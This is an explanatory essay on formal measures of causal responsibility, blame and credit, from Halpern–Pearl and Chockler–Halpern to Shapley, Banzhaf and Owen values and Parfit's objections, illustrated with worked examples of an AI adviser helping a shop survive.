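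They suggest fixing this with weights. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can only bear 999. The plain rule gives each person 1/2. The weighted rule divides a cause's weight by the combined weight of that cause and whatever must change to make it decisive, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. If we give the three friends a combined weight of 3, the AI is back at 1/4. This works well for garbage because we can weigh it, but the weight of the advice is most of what we were trying to find out.

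The degree also depends only on the easiest way for a cause to become decisive. Suppose the shop needed good advice about both its website and its supplier. The AI gave good advice about both, one friend about the website, and another friend about the supplier. The AI and the first friend are jointly a cause of the survival, and so are the AI and the second friend. Each adviser gets a degree of 1/2, although the AI backed up both friends and neither friend could have replaced it alone.

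Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the number of causes an agent takes part in should affect its responsibility. They study agents who make a sequence of decisions, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose the AI recommends a dishonest supplier in three messages, any one of which would have persuaded the owner. Two messages must be removed before the third is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, whereas a single message would have had a degree of 1. If we judge the AI by the degree of each message, it can reduce its responsibility for bad advice by repeating it. The paper proposes a family of methods under which an agent can't lower its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change.

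### What the adviser expected

Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame uses the adviser's beliefs instead of the facts. Blame is the adviser's average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

Suppose the AI thought it 50% likely that the friend would give the same advice, and took the owner's willingness and the loan for granted. If the friend stays silent, the AI's degree is 1. If the friend speaks, it is 1/2. So its blame is:

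0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The arithmetic of "blame" is the same for good outcomes. The friend did speak, so the AI's actual degree of responsibility was 1/2. If the AI had also thought there was only a 60% chance that the owner was willing to act, its degree of blame would be 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, because if the owner is unwilling, there is no survival for the advice to cause.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his bullets are blanks would have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.

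The degree of blame also depends on whether we use the adviser's beliefs from before or after the outcome. In the earlier case, 60 of 100 shops survive with the AI's advice and 50 would have survived without it. Suppose that hidden facts determine which ones. Before it gives the advice, the AI should expect to be decisive in 10% of shops, so its blame for any one survival is 0.1. Once we learn that a particular shop has survived, the figure rises to one in six. Chockler and Halpern define blame by the earlier beliefs, but note that some legal theories use the later ones. The earlier beliefs seem better for judging an adviser, since the later ones make the same advice look more important just because the shop survived.

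### How much difference the advice was expected to make

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what an agent did with what it could have done instead. They first ask how much the action raised the probability of the outcome relative to an alternative, and count a fall as zero. Then they reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

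blameworthiness = rise in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

N sets how much cost matters, and it must be greater than the cost of any available action. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result.

Suppose the AI recommends an insurance policy without reading the small print, which leaves the shop with a 50% chance of closing. Reading it would have taken 2 more units of effort and led to a better policy, with a 30% chance of closing. Not reading it therefore raised the chance of closing by 0.2. If N is 10, the AI's blameworthiness for the closure is 0.2 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.16. If N is 100, it is 0.196, and if N is 4, it is 0.1.

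Some discount for cost is clearly needed. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and we don't normally blame him for declining. But they admit the size of the discount is somewhat subjective, and an AI company could defend almost any shortcut by choosing a small enough N.

For good outcomes, they instead measure praise against a default action, such as doing nothing. If they compared an action with every alternative, Bob would get full praise for Tom's survival merely because he could have shot Tom and didn't, and an AI could get credit for every shop it didn't ruin. Effort now raises the score instead of lowering it, unless an easier action would have worked just as well. The agent must also have intended the outcome. It isn't obvious what effort or intention would mean for a chatbot, but comparison with a default makes sense for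 any adviser.

Let's ignore cost and take silence as the default. If the AI thought the friend was 50% likely to speak, then by its own estimate its advice raised the shop's chance of survival from 50% to 100%. Its score is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.75 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. If the AI was certain that the friend would speak, its score is 0. If each was certain that the other would speak, both score 0, although the shop would have closed if neither had spoken.

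Beckers finds this unacceptable when the outcome is a death. Imagine a firing squad whose ten members all have live bullets and all know that the others will shoot. No member changes the prisoner's chance of dying, so nobody is blameworthy. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with overfishing, and suggest also assessing the group as if it were one agent.)

Beckers's solution has a causal condition and an epistemic one, meaning a condition about what the agent believed. The action must have caused the outcome under the CNESS definition. The agent must also have had an alternative that, by its own probabilities, satisfies one of these:

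- The alternative made the outcome less likely.
- The alternative left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent would be the one to cause it.

Each member of the squad is now responsible, because holding fire would not have made the death any more likely and would have kept that member from causing it. Another of Beckers's examples shows why avoiding the outcome comes first. An assassin can flip a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode, and he thinks the chance of an explosion is 60% if he leaves the switch alone. Because of the wiring, his chance of counting as a cause is 40% if he flips the switch and 60% if he doesn't. If the rule only required him to avoid being a cause, he should therefore set off the bomb.

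Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the rise in the probability of the outcome plus α times the rise in the probability of causing it. Beckers doesn't fix the weight α, but suppose it is 0.25. The table compares the three measures for the AI's advice in the original shop, depending on how likely the AI thought it was that the friend would also speak.

| Chance that the friend speaks | Chockler–Halpern blame | Rise in probability only | Beckers's degree, α = 0.25 |
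| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three fall as the advice becomes more redundant. Beckers and Chockler–Halpern agree in the middle row only because of the α we chose. Beckers's degree can exceed 1, as it does in the top row, so it is not a percentage.

Measures based on expectations give a dependable adviser more credit than the rule about normality did. Suppose the AI gives this advice 90% of the time, the friend gives it 10% of the time, both know this, and this time both speak. The AI could expect its advice to raise the chance of survival from 10% to 100%, while the friend could expect to raise it only from 90% to 100%, so the AI gets more credit. Beckers makes the same point about a reliable assassin and a hesitant one who shoot the same victim.

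### An adviser that should have known better

Suppose the AI recommends a payment provider for the online store. A month earlier, the provider had published a notice that it might shut down, and anyone who read it would have put the chance at 60%. The AI had web access but didn't check for news about the provider, and believed that neither this provider nor its main rival could fail. The provider shuts down, the owner loses her takings, and the store closes. The store would have survived with the rival, and nothing else threatened it.

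The recommendation's degree of responsibility for the closure is 1, whatever the AI knew. But judged by the AI's own beliefs, its blame is 0, because it didn't consider any situation in which the recommendation would close the shop. Its blameworthiness is also 0, since it thought the two providers equally safe. Beckers's epistemic condition fails for the same reason, so the AI isn't responsible on his account either. An AI that never checked anything would usually avoid blame under these last three rules.

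If we use the beliefs it would have had after reading the notice, blame rises to 0.6, and so does blameworthiness before any discount for the effort of checking. Beckers's condition now holds, because the rival provider would have lowered the chance of closure from 60% to 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their formula can use whichever probabilities we consider most appropriate, and that these should not always be the agent's own. They mention a drunk driver who thinks an accident unlikely and a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. Chockler and Halpern likewise note that a lawyer could argue that the doctor in their example should have known about the side effect. Beckers is less clear, because he introduces the epistemic condition in terms of what an agent should have been able to foresee but uses the agent's own probabilities in the formal version.

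Using the beliefs that the AI should have had is plainly better here, but someone has to decide what those beliefs are. That is easy for a public notice that a quick search would find, and harder for a rumour on a traders' forum.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a standard of blameworthiness specifically for AI. They consider systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. They want to judge the AI by what a responsible AI ought to take into account, which always includes whether asking a human would help. They object to measuring blameworthiness by real-world probabilities.

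They sort bad outcomes by asking what would have happened if a human had decided without the AI. An outcome is avoidable if the human alone would have prevented it, and inevitable if it would have happened anyway. They then divide the inevitable outcomes according to whether the AI flagged the case:

| Outcome | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
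| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, flagged | The human who decided |

The middle row is surprising because flagging the case would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, but argue that the AI didn't know the human would fail too and should have asked. Their approach therefore differs from all the measures above, which give an agent nothing for an outcome it neither caused nor made more likely.

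In the payment provider case, "I haven't checked whether this company is sound" would count as a flag. The AI and its designers are responsible if the owner would have chosen the rival on her own, because the closure was then avoidable. They are also responsible if she would have picked the same failing provider anyway, unless the AI gave that warning. Ignorance doesn't excuse the AI in either case, which seems right. The scheme also gives designers a reason to make the AI disclose what it hasn't checked.

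It also fits advice less well because a shopkeeper who takes advice always makes the final decision herself, so the danger is that the AI will mislead her. Suppose the AI warns her that it hasn't checked, she trusts it anyway, and she would have chosen better alone. By the definitions, this outcome is avoidable and the AI is responsible. But Qi, Schölkopf and Jin explain avoidable outcomes as ones that the AI could have prevented by asking for human help, and here the AI did ask. Their scheme also gives no numbers, and they designed it only for bad outcomes.

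An adviser can get less credit for a good outcome if we go by what it should have known instead of what it believed. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone else has told the shopkeeper to go online. Its expected degree of responsibility for her survival is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it had checked, it would have found that 90% of shopkeepers hear this from somebody else, which lowers its expected responsibility to 0.55. If we use the AI's own beliefs, it gets more credit by not finding out how common its advice is.

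## Can credit be divided so that the shares add up?

A natural way to divide credit is to remove each cause in turn and measure how much of the result is lost. In the original shop example, the owner's willingness (H) and the loan (L) each have an effect of 1, while the AI's advice (A) and the friend's (F) each have an effect of 0. The effects add up to 2, even though only one shop survived.

The total can also be too small. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so the two effects total 0. Rescaling can't raise that total to 1, because both effects are 0. Halving the shop's effects does make them add up to 1, but the advice then gets no credit, although the shop could not have survived with no advice at all.

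The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that effects don't have to add up. If two of three judges vote for a debater, she and both of those judges each made the whole difference to her win. That seems right about effects, but saying what part of the shop's survival belongs to the AI requires shares that do add up.

### Averaging over every order

In cooperative game theory, we start with no causes and add them one at a time, recording how much each one adds to the outcome. We need the coalition value of every group of causes, which is the outcome, or its probability, when only that group is present. In the shop example, three groups have a value of 1: the willing owner and the loan with the AI's advice, the friend's advice, or both. The other thirteen groups have a value of 0.

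How much a cause adds depends on its place in the order. In the order H, L, A, F, the AI's advice saves the shop and the friend's adds nothing. If we swap the two advisers, the reverse is true. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging what each cause adds over all possible orders.

The four causes can be arranged in 24 orders. The AI's advice is decisive only if it comes after the owner's willingness and the loan but before the friend's advice. This happens in two orders, because the willingness and the loan can come in either order. So the AI's share is 2/24, or 1/12, and so is the friend's. The owner's willingness is decisive in the six orders where it comes last and in the four where it comes third, after the loan and one adviser. Its share is 10/24, or 5/12, and so is the loan's. The four shares add up to 1.

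For larger problems there is a formula:

share of cause i = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of causes, |S| is the number of causes in group S, and v is the coalition value. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the value i adds to them. The AI's advice adds value only to the group made up of the owner's willingness and the loan, so its share is 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12.

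The averaging covers every possible order, so the result is the same even if the owner heard the advice before she got the loan. Sempere considers this an advantage. In one of his examples, a project worth 15 units needs $1,000 each from Alice and Bob. If Alice waits until Bob has paid, she can claim that her money achieved all 15. Averaging gives them 7.5 each, whoever pays first. Likewise, an AI company can't claim full credit by treating the contributions of the owner and the bank as already in place.

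The Shapley value gives a necessary contribution a smaller share when more people can supply it. If the AI were the only adviser, it, the owner's willingness and the loan would each get 1/3. If one friend gave the same advice, the AI's share would fall to 1/12 and the two advisers' combined share would be 1/6. With thirty such friends, the AI's degree of responsibility would be 1/31, but its Shapley share would be about 1/16,000. All 31 advisers together would get 1/528, though the shop still needed one of them.

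### Why only one rule is left

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four requirements, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total effect.
- Symmetry: two causes that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Zero for idle causes: a cause that never adds anything to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add two problems together, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

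We can see why on the shop. Since every variable is 0 or 1, "A or F" is the same as A + F − AF, so the equation for survival becomes:

Y = HLA + HLF − HLAF

Each term can be treated as a separate problem in which nothing happens unless every cause in the term is present. In HLA, the friend makes no difference and gets 0, and the other three are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry give them 1/3 each. In HLF, the AI likewise gets 0 and the other three get 1/3 each. In HLAF, all four get 1/4. Additivity then requires the shares to be combined in the same way as the terms. The AI gets 1/3 + 0 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the owner's willingness gets 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12. Any set of coalition values breaks down into terms like these in exactly one way, so the argument works for every problem.

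Young proved a theorem in 1985 that leads to the same rule but keeps only efficiency and symmetry, replacing the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use this theorem in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. Under strong monotonicity, if a cause adds at least as much to every group in one problem as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. A cause that adds exactly the same amounts in two problems therefore gets the same share in both.

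To apply this, suppose an odd shop survives exactly when the owner is willing, the bank lends, the AI advises and the friend keeps quiet. As in the real shop, the AI adds 1 to a willing owner with a loan and 0 to any other group. The friend adds −1 when the other three causes are present and 0 otherwise. She would add the same amounts in a third problem, where all four causes together produce −1 and smaller groups produce 0. Symmetry and efficiency give each cause −1/4 in that problem, so the friend's share in the odd shop is also −1/4. The odd shop fails when all four causes are present, so its shares must total 0, and the other three causes, which are interchangeable, get 1/12 each. Since the AI adds the same amounts in the real shop, its share there must also be 1/12.

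### Partners and causes

In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) attribute the Shapley value's appeal to this uniqueness and to its seemingly universal applicability. The axioms are easy to accept for partners sharing a profit but harder to accept for causes.

Efficiency makes sense for partners because they are dividing a fixed sum of money, so whatever one gets, the others can't have. Credit for a shop's survival isn't limited in this way. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a 1968 argument by Cooper that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members, just as no ingredient of a delicious stew has its own portion of the flavour. They think Cooper would reject efficiency in such cases. The shop resembles the stew because neither the advice nor the loan is worth anything without the other.

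In other cases, each cause makes a separate contribution, and the contributions add up to the whole effect. Sober (2010) begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force, so we can calculate each separately and add them. The shop's revenue could be similar. If the AI's advice brought in $3,000 and the friend's brought in $2,000, and neither figure depended on the other adviser, those would be their shares. We would get the same shares by adding the causes in any order, or by removing each one on its own. We need Shapley's rule only when causes interact, and then we can't point to separate contributions to justify the numbers.

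Symmetry gives the letter that the owner never opened the same share as the AI advice she followed, 1/12 each. The letter was a backup for the advice, so the coalition values are the same as in the original shop. Baier and colleagues distinguish backward-looking measures, which explain something that has happened, from forward-looking ones, which describe each agent's power over what could happen. The letter had as much power as the AI's advice, but it played no part in what happened.

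We can repair this by borrowing from the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and holding fixed the fact that she did not act on the letter. The shop then depends on the owner's willingness, the loan and the AI's advice, which get 1/3 each, and the letter gets 0. The AI's share is now four times as large. So we still have to decide what caused what before we can use the axioms to divide the credit.

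Additivity is useful because it lets us average over uncertainty. Suppose again that there is a 70% chance the owner would have acted on her friend's word alone. If so, the AI's share is 1/12, and if not, it is 1/3. Its expected share is 0.7 × 1/12 + 0.3 × 1/3, or about 16%, compared with 6% for the friend and 39% each for the owner's willingness and the loan. We get the same figures if we put the probabilities into the coalition values first. But additivity is hard to defend as a principle about one shop that either survived or didn't. A term like "minus HLAF" is part of the arithmetic and doesn't correspond to anything that happened. Young's axioms avoid such sums, but they tie the AI's credit to its share in a shop that the friend's advice would have ruined.

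The rule that idle causes get no credit is the least controversial. All of these numbers also depend on which causes we count and what we assume would have happened without each one, and the axioms don't determine either.

### Counting groups instead of orders

The Banzhaf index, first designed to measure voting power, does not depend on the order in which causes are added. A cause's score is the fraction of all possible groups of the other causes for which adding it changes the outcome. Adding the AI's advice changes the outcome for one of eight groups, so it scores 1/8, as does the friend's. The owner's willingness and the loan each change the outcome for three groups and score 3/8.

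These scores happen to add up to 1. If the shop had needed both advisers, each of the four causes would score 1/8 and the total would be 1/2. The normalised version divides each score by the total so that the shares add up to 1. It satisfies efficiency and symmetry and gives idle causes nothing, but it must violate additivity because only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, reach a similar measure from the philosophical side. They start with Wright's NESS test and describe their favoured measure as a generalised version of the normalised Banzhaf index. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, explains that the measure counts how many times a cause helped to bring about the effect and divides this by the total count for all the causes. He notes that it matches one of two voting indices, depending on how we read the NESS test.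 If we count every sufficient set in which the cause is necessary, we get the normalised Banzhaf index. If we count only sufficient sets in which every member is necessary, the shop has two, one for each adviser, and the AI gets 1/6.

| Rule | AI's advice | Friend's advice | Owner's willingness | Loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of taking it away | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
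| Normalised Banzhaf index | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Sufficient sets with nothing to spare | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last three rows each add up to 1, but the AI's share in the bottom row is twice its Shapley value, so an AI company would prefer the bottom row and a bank would prefer the Shapley shares.

Kaiserman has a different complaint about Braham and van Hees's measure. If a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together caused a crash, and neither would have been enough alone, the measure gives each 1/2, however drunk the driver was. The Shapley value does the same, because it divides credit equally whenever every cause was necessary.

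Kaiserman agrees with those who say that causation has no degrees, but thinks that contributions to it do. He compares this to two people who surround a tree by joining hands. Surrounding a tree doesn't come in degrees, but the person with longer arms contributes more to it. In the same way, a cause contributes more if it came closer to guaranteeing the effect by itself. To measure a cause's contribution, Kaiserman takes the probability of the effect if we intervene to bring about that cause, and divides it by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes that worked together.

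Two sets of causes were each sufficient for the shop's survival, so on his approach the survival was caused twice over. If each of the four causes had an independent 50% chance of occurring, the shop's chance of survival is 25% given the AI's advice, and 37.5% given either the owner's willingness or the loan. Within the set that includes the AI's advice, the advice therefore contributes 0.25, and the willingness and the loan contribute 0.375 each. If 90% of owners would have been willing, the advice's share rises to 0.3 and the loan's to 0.45, while the share for willingness falls to 0.25. This fits how people commonly give less credit to things they could have taken for granted.

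But Kaiserman's figures add up to 1 only within each set, so he doesn't offer a single share for a cause that belongs to both sets. A cause's figure also shrinks as we mention more causes. He accepts that the driver's drunkenness might contribute 0.6 alongside the rain, and much less once we include the tyres and the slope of the road.

This dispute can also matter in the ethics of war. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* describes an argument that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute so little to an unjust war. If causation has no degrees, that argument needs some other basis, such as what civilians could have prevented.

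### Blame that nobody could avoid alone

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide blame, not causation. They start with an example in which 100 fishermen live by a lake and all the fish die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, each fisherman is almost blameless because he hardly changed the probability of the outcome, yet the group is clearly to blame.

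Their solution is to calculate the group's blame first, by asking what it could have achieved by coordinating:

group blame = possible fall in the probability of the outcome × (N − extra cost of coordinating)/N

N and the choice of alternative work the same way as for a single agent. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating would be so hard that the group's blame is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, the group's blame is high. Friedenberg and Halpern also calculate the blame of every subgroup and use the results as coalition values. A group is always at least as blameworthy as any subgroup within it, since it could have let the subgroup act.

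They give no figures for the lake, but we can work out a simple version. Suppose any group could agree to stop overfishing at no cost, while everyone outside it would certainly carry on. At least 91 fishermen would have to agree, so only groups of at least that size have any blame. The fishermen are interchangeable, so each gets 1/100 of the blame.

The same method helps with the two advisers who each scored 0 because they were certain that the other would speak. If we take the owner and the loan as given, the two advisers together could have expected to raise the business's chance of survival from 0 to 1. If we also treat credit like blame and ignore costs, each adviser gets 1/2.

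The method can be less intuitive when people differ. In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. The first member believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that each member who applied social pressure could raise everyone's chance by five percentage points. Changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, on top of 100 for each person applying pressure. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073.

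If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blame would rise to 0.120. The group's blame would stay the same, because the group's best plan was to apply pressure without her switching. If she thought pressure was less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, while hers would rise slightly to 0.079 because her own vote would matter more. If she had voted yes, her blame would still be 0.022, because she could have pressured the others.

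Efficiency is guaranteed only when all the shares are calculated from the same set of beliefs. If we judge each committee member by her own beliefs, as Friedenberg and Halpern do in this example, the seven figures come from seven different calculations and need not add up to anyone's total. If an AI and a friend expected different things, we would have to choose whose expectations to use before dividing blame or credit between them.

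### Should anyone act on a share?

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues against dividing results at all. One of the mistakes he describes is the "share-of-the-total" view, which holds that each person who helps to produce a benefit is responsible for a fixed part of it. He argues that we should instead look at the difference each person makes.

The magazine Philosophy Now retells Parfit's examples. A hundred people are in danger, and four rescuers are enough to save them. Someone who joins as a fifth can claim a share of 20 lives, but she saves nobody, so she should go wherever she can save even one. In another case, the hundred will die unless she and three others all take part, but she could save fifty people elsewhere by herself. Her share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so the solo rescue looks better. But if the other three are going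 anyway, fifty people live instead of a hundred if she chooses the solo rescue. The Shapley value also gives shares of 20 and 25, because the rescuers are interchangeable in both cases, so Parfit's objection applies to it too.

Sempere's post started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do the most good with their time and money. His best example against crediting people with the difference they make involves twenty people who can each do a project worth 10 units alone, or all join one worth 100 that needs every one of them. Each could say that joining makes a difference of 100, but together they would produce 100 when they could have produced 200 separately. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who maximised their shares would work separately. He also argues informally that, in general, people who each maximise their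 Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good.

Critics on the forum replied with cases like Parfit's. Suppose one donor is 99.9% certain to fund a project that saves three lives and has room for only one gift. A second donor could also give to it, or could save one life through a project that nobody else will fund. A simple Shapley calculation gives her 1.5 lives for duplicating the first gift, so she would choose that, and one fewer person would live. With shares calculated this way, the case is a counterexample to Sempere's general claim. His example of twenty people is also less of a problem for Parfit than it seems. Joining makes a difference of 100 only if the other nineteen are joining too, and in that case joining is the right choice. The twenty people lack a way to agree on the better plan.

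Defenders of the Shapley value answered that we shouldn't count people as players once their decisions are settled. If the first donor's gift is treated as part of the background, the second donor's share for duplicating it is almost nothing, which is the right answer. But with only one player left, the Shapley value is just the difference that player makes, which is the test Parfit recommends. A better reply is that large donors deal with each other year after year and adjust their giving to how others decide, so their choices are rarely as settled as they are in the examples. That is a good reason to negotiate with the other donors, but it doesn't show that a gift that saves nobody should be credited with 1.5 lives.

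Parfit's argument is therefore stronger for decisions. It doesn't apply to credit assigned afterwards, because a share can't lead anyone to choose the wrong rescue once the rescue is over. Parfit also holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it made no difference alone. If the same reasoning applies to good outcomes, redundant contributors can still earn credit, and the AI and the friend saved the shop together, much as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition makes them a joint cause. We need a further reason to split that credit between them, such as a bonus that somebody has to pay out.

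## What must be decided before a Shapley share is computed?

The AI's Shapley share of 1/12 depended on a list of four causes, a comparison with the case where no advice was given, and a rule for what happens when a cause is missing. The Shapley axioms don't determine any of these. The share also depended on averaging over every order of the causes, which follows only if we accept the symmetry axiom.

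Much of the research on these choices comes from machine learning, where people use Shapley values to explain predictions. They treat a model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's age and income, as players that together produced the prediction.

### How many causes are there?

Suppose the bank first approves the loan and later pays it out. If we count these as two separate necessary causes, there are five causes. The AI's advice is then decisive only if it comes after the owner's willingness and both of the bank's steps, but before the friend's advice. This happens in 6 of the 120 orders, so the AI's share falls from 1/12 to 1/20. The bank's total rises from 5/12 to 3/5, although its actions are the same under both counts.

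| How we describe the causes | AI's advice | Friend's advice | Owner's willingness | Loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four separate causes | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Loan as two steps | 1/20 | 1/20 | 3/10 | 3/5 in total |
| All advice as one cause | 1/3 with the friend's | 1/3 with the AI's | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Friend left out and assumed silent | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Friend left out and assumed to speak | 0 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

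Treating the AI's advice and the friend's advice as one cause doubles their combined share from 1/6 to 1/3. Leaving the friend out can raise or lower the AI's share. The AI gets 1/3 if we assume she was silent, but nothing if we treat her advice as part of the background, like the internet connection. So besides listing the causes, we need to say what we assume about everything that isn't on the list.

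Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a similar problem with predictions. Suppose a model has two inputs and we add an exact copy of one of them. The predictions for real cases don't change, but the shares of both original inputs can. The shares of the copied input and its copy need not add up to the input's original share. Two discrimination audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures if one input is a protected characteristic and another tracks it perfectly.

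### Putting causes into groups

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, is a version of the Shapley value for players who form groups. We sort the causes into groups and average only over orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively. If the two advisers form a group and the other causes stand alone, there are 12 such orders. The AI's advice is decisive in the two where the advisers come last and the AI comes before the friend, so it gets 1/6. The friend's advice also gets 1/6, and the owner's willingness and the loan get 1/3 each.

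Grouping the causes solves the problem in the loan example. If the bank's two steps form a group, they split 1/3 between them and the AI's share stays at 1/6. Grouping also means that extra advisers reduce the AI's share by less. With thirty friends in the advisers' group, the AI gets 1/93 instead of about 1/16,000.

But someone still has to choose the groups. If the friend advised the owner by both phone and letter, and we count the call and the letter as separate members of the advisers' group, the AI's share falls from 1/6 to 1/9. We could put the two in a subgroup to restore the 1/6. The choice is harder if the friend is also the owner's wife. We might then group her advice with the owner's willingness, as the contribution of one household. The AI's advice can be decisive only after the owner's willingness has come in, and by then the friend's advice will have come in too. So the AI gets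 0, the friend 1/12, the owner's willingness 5/12 and the loan 1/2.

If we instead group the AI with the owner, as a tool and its user, the AI gets 1/12 and the friend gets 0. The Owen value works well for two steps taken by one bank, because the steps obviously belong together. With the advisers, people would no longer have to agree on how many causes there are, but they would disagree about which causes to group.

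### Compared with what?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it makes sense to ask how far an input is "responsible" for a result only after specifying what the input would have been instead. We have been comparing the AI's advice with no advice, but without the AI, the shopkeeper might have gone to an ordinary business adviser. If that adviser would certainly have told her the same thing, the AI's share is 0. If there is a 60% chance of this, the AI adds only 0.4 to a willing owner with a loan, and its share is 0.4 × 1/12, or 1/30.

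The other causes need a baseline too. If this bank had refused the loan, another might have agreed. An AI company could compare its advice with silence but the bank with other banks that would have lent the money. The loan then gets no credit, and the AI's share doubles to 1/6. Comparing every cause with an ordinary replacement seems fairer, but if the shop would have survived with all the replacements, there is no credit to divide, because the shares add up to the difference between what happened and the baseline.

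In machine learning, the baseline is often an average over the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defends the general idea with a psychological theory that people explain events by contrasting them with something more normal. What counts as normal depends on the context. A temperature of 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, so it should explain bike rentals differently in the two seasons. Kumar and colleagues object that an average may not correspond to anything that could happen. If half of all shops survive, the average outcome is half a surviving shop. An average baseline would also give AI advice less credit as more shopkeepers used it, because the average would already include more of its benefit.

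The right comparison depends on why we are asking. A shopkeeper choosing between advisers should compare the AI with the adviser she would otherwise use. She only needs to know the difference this makes to her chance of survival, so she doesn't have to divide credit. Baier and colleagues would call her question forward-looking.

For credit, it often makes more sense to compare the AI's advice with no advice. A plumber who fixes a leak deserves credit even if any other plumber could have fixed it. If we always compared people with an ordinary replacement, nobody in a uniformly competent profession would get any credit. But comparing the AI with an ordinary adviser is appropriate if the AI company wants to charge more than that adviser does.

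For blame, we should usually compare the AI with a careful adviser. In the earlier insurance example, the shop had a 50% chance of closing with the AI's policy and 30% with the better one. Suppose that if the AI had said nothing, the owner would have bought no insurance and the chance would have been 70%. The AI's advice then lowered the chance of closing by 20 points compared with saying nothing. But the chance was still 20 points higher than with a careful adviser, and only this comparison explains why the owner has a complaint.

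### What do we do about missing causes?

We calculated the shop's coalition values by setting each missing cause to 0 and solving the equation. Another approach is to average the observed outcomes of shops that have the causes in the coalition, but this is risky because it relies on correlation.

We can adapt a small example that Janzing and colleagues use to show the problem. Suppose half the shops in a town use the AI and all of them survive, while all the others close. The AI company puts a badge in the window of every shop that uses the AI, but the badge has no effect on survival. We want to explain why a shop with both the advice and the badge survived.

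| Causes in the group | Survival rate in the data | Survival rate if we intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Badge only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Advice only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

This shop survived and the average survival rate is 1/2, so the shares must add up to 1/2. In the data, learning about the badge raises the expected survival rate by 1/2 if we don't yet know about the advice, and by nothing if we do. The badge gets the average of these, 1/4, and so does the advice. If we instead put badges on shops at random, the badges don't affect survival, so the badge gets 0 and the advice gets 1/2.

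The axiom about idle causes doesn't prevent this mistake, because the badge changes the coalition values in the middle column. The axiom can prevent it only if we first choose suitable coalition values.

To explain what a computer program does with its inputs, Janzing and colleagues set some inputs by hand and draw the rest from their usual distribution, as if changing one input left the others alone. This suits a program, but advice works by changing another input, the person's decision. Suppose the owner goes online only if the AI tells her to, and the shop survives only if she goes online. If we set the advice but draw her decision from what shopkeepers usually do, the advice makes no difference and her decision gets all the credit.

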